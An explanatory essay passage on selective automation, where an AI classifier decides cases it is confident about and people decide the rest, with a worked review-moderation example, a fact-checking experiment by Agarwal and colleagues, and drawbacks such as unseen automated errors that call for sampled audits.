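If people make decisions worse when they review the AI's confident recommendations, one solution is selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Tripadvisor already moderates reviews roughly this way, and its human moderators see only about one review in twenty.

A hypothetical example shows how this can help. Suppose a calibrated classifier is 95% sure about 700 reviews and 60% sure about another 300. Moderators who see its advice get 88% of the first group right and 65% of the second, compared with 64% of the second without advice.

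| Who decides | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Moderators with advice decide everything | 811 |
| The classifier decides everything | 845 |
| The classifier decides 700, moderators without advice decide 300 | 857 |
| The classifier decides 700, moderators with advice decide 300 | 860 |

Most of the gain comes from dividing the reviews between the classifier and the moderators. The classifier's advice adds only three correct decisions because the moderators now see only the reviews on which it helps little.

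Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern experimentally. They first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, used the results to predict how five arrangements would perform, and then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement automated the confident cases and showed people the AI's probability for the rest. But it did not differ significantly from one that automated the same cases and gave people no AI help with the others.

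Withholding advice when the AI is uncertain may help in some settings. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described work in which AI advice made people more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Advice still helps when people have to make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, people were significantly more accurate with the AI's probabilities than without them. A signal with only three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as the exact probability, so it is a simple baseline against which to test later explanations.

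Selective automation also has drawbacks. In the hypothetical example, the classifier gets 35 of the 700 automated reviews wrong, and no moderator sees those errors. The method fails when the AI gives wrong answers with high confidence, as GPT-5 often did on the law school questions. A company would therefore need to keep checking a sample of the automated decisions, especially when the kinds of cases change.

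The fact-checking experiment also tested probabilities rather than explanations. On an uncertain statement, a link to a reliable source could give a person information that a probability of 55% doesn't. The results therefore don't rule out that explanations could help with uncertain statements, but they would have to help people find the answer themselves, since the AI's answer is barely better than a guess.

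Sending some statements to people may improve accuracy less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements, but it would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.
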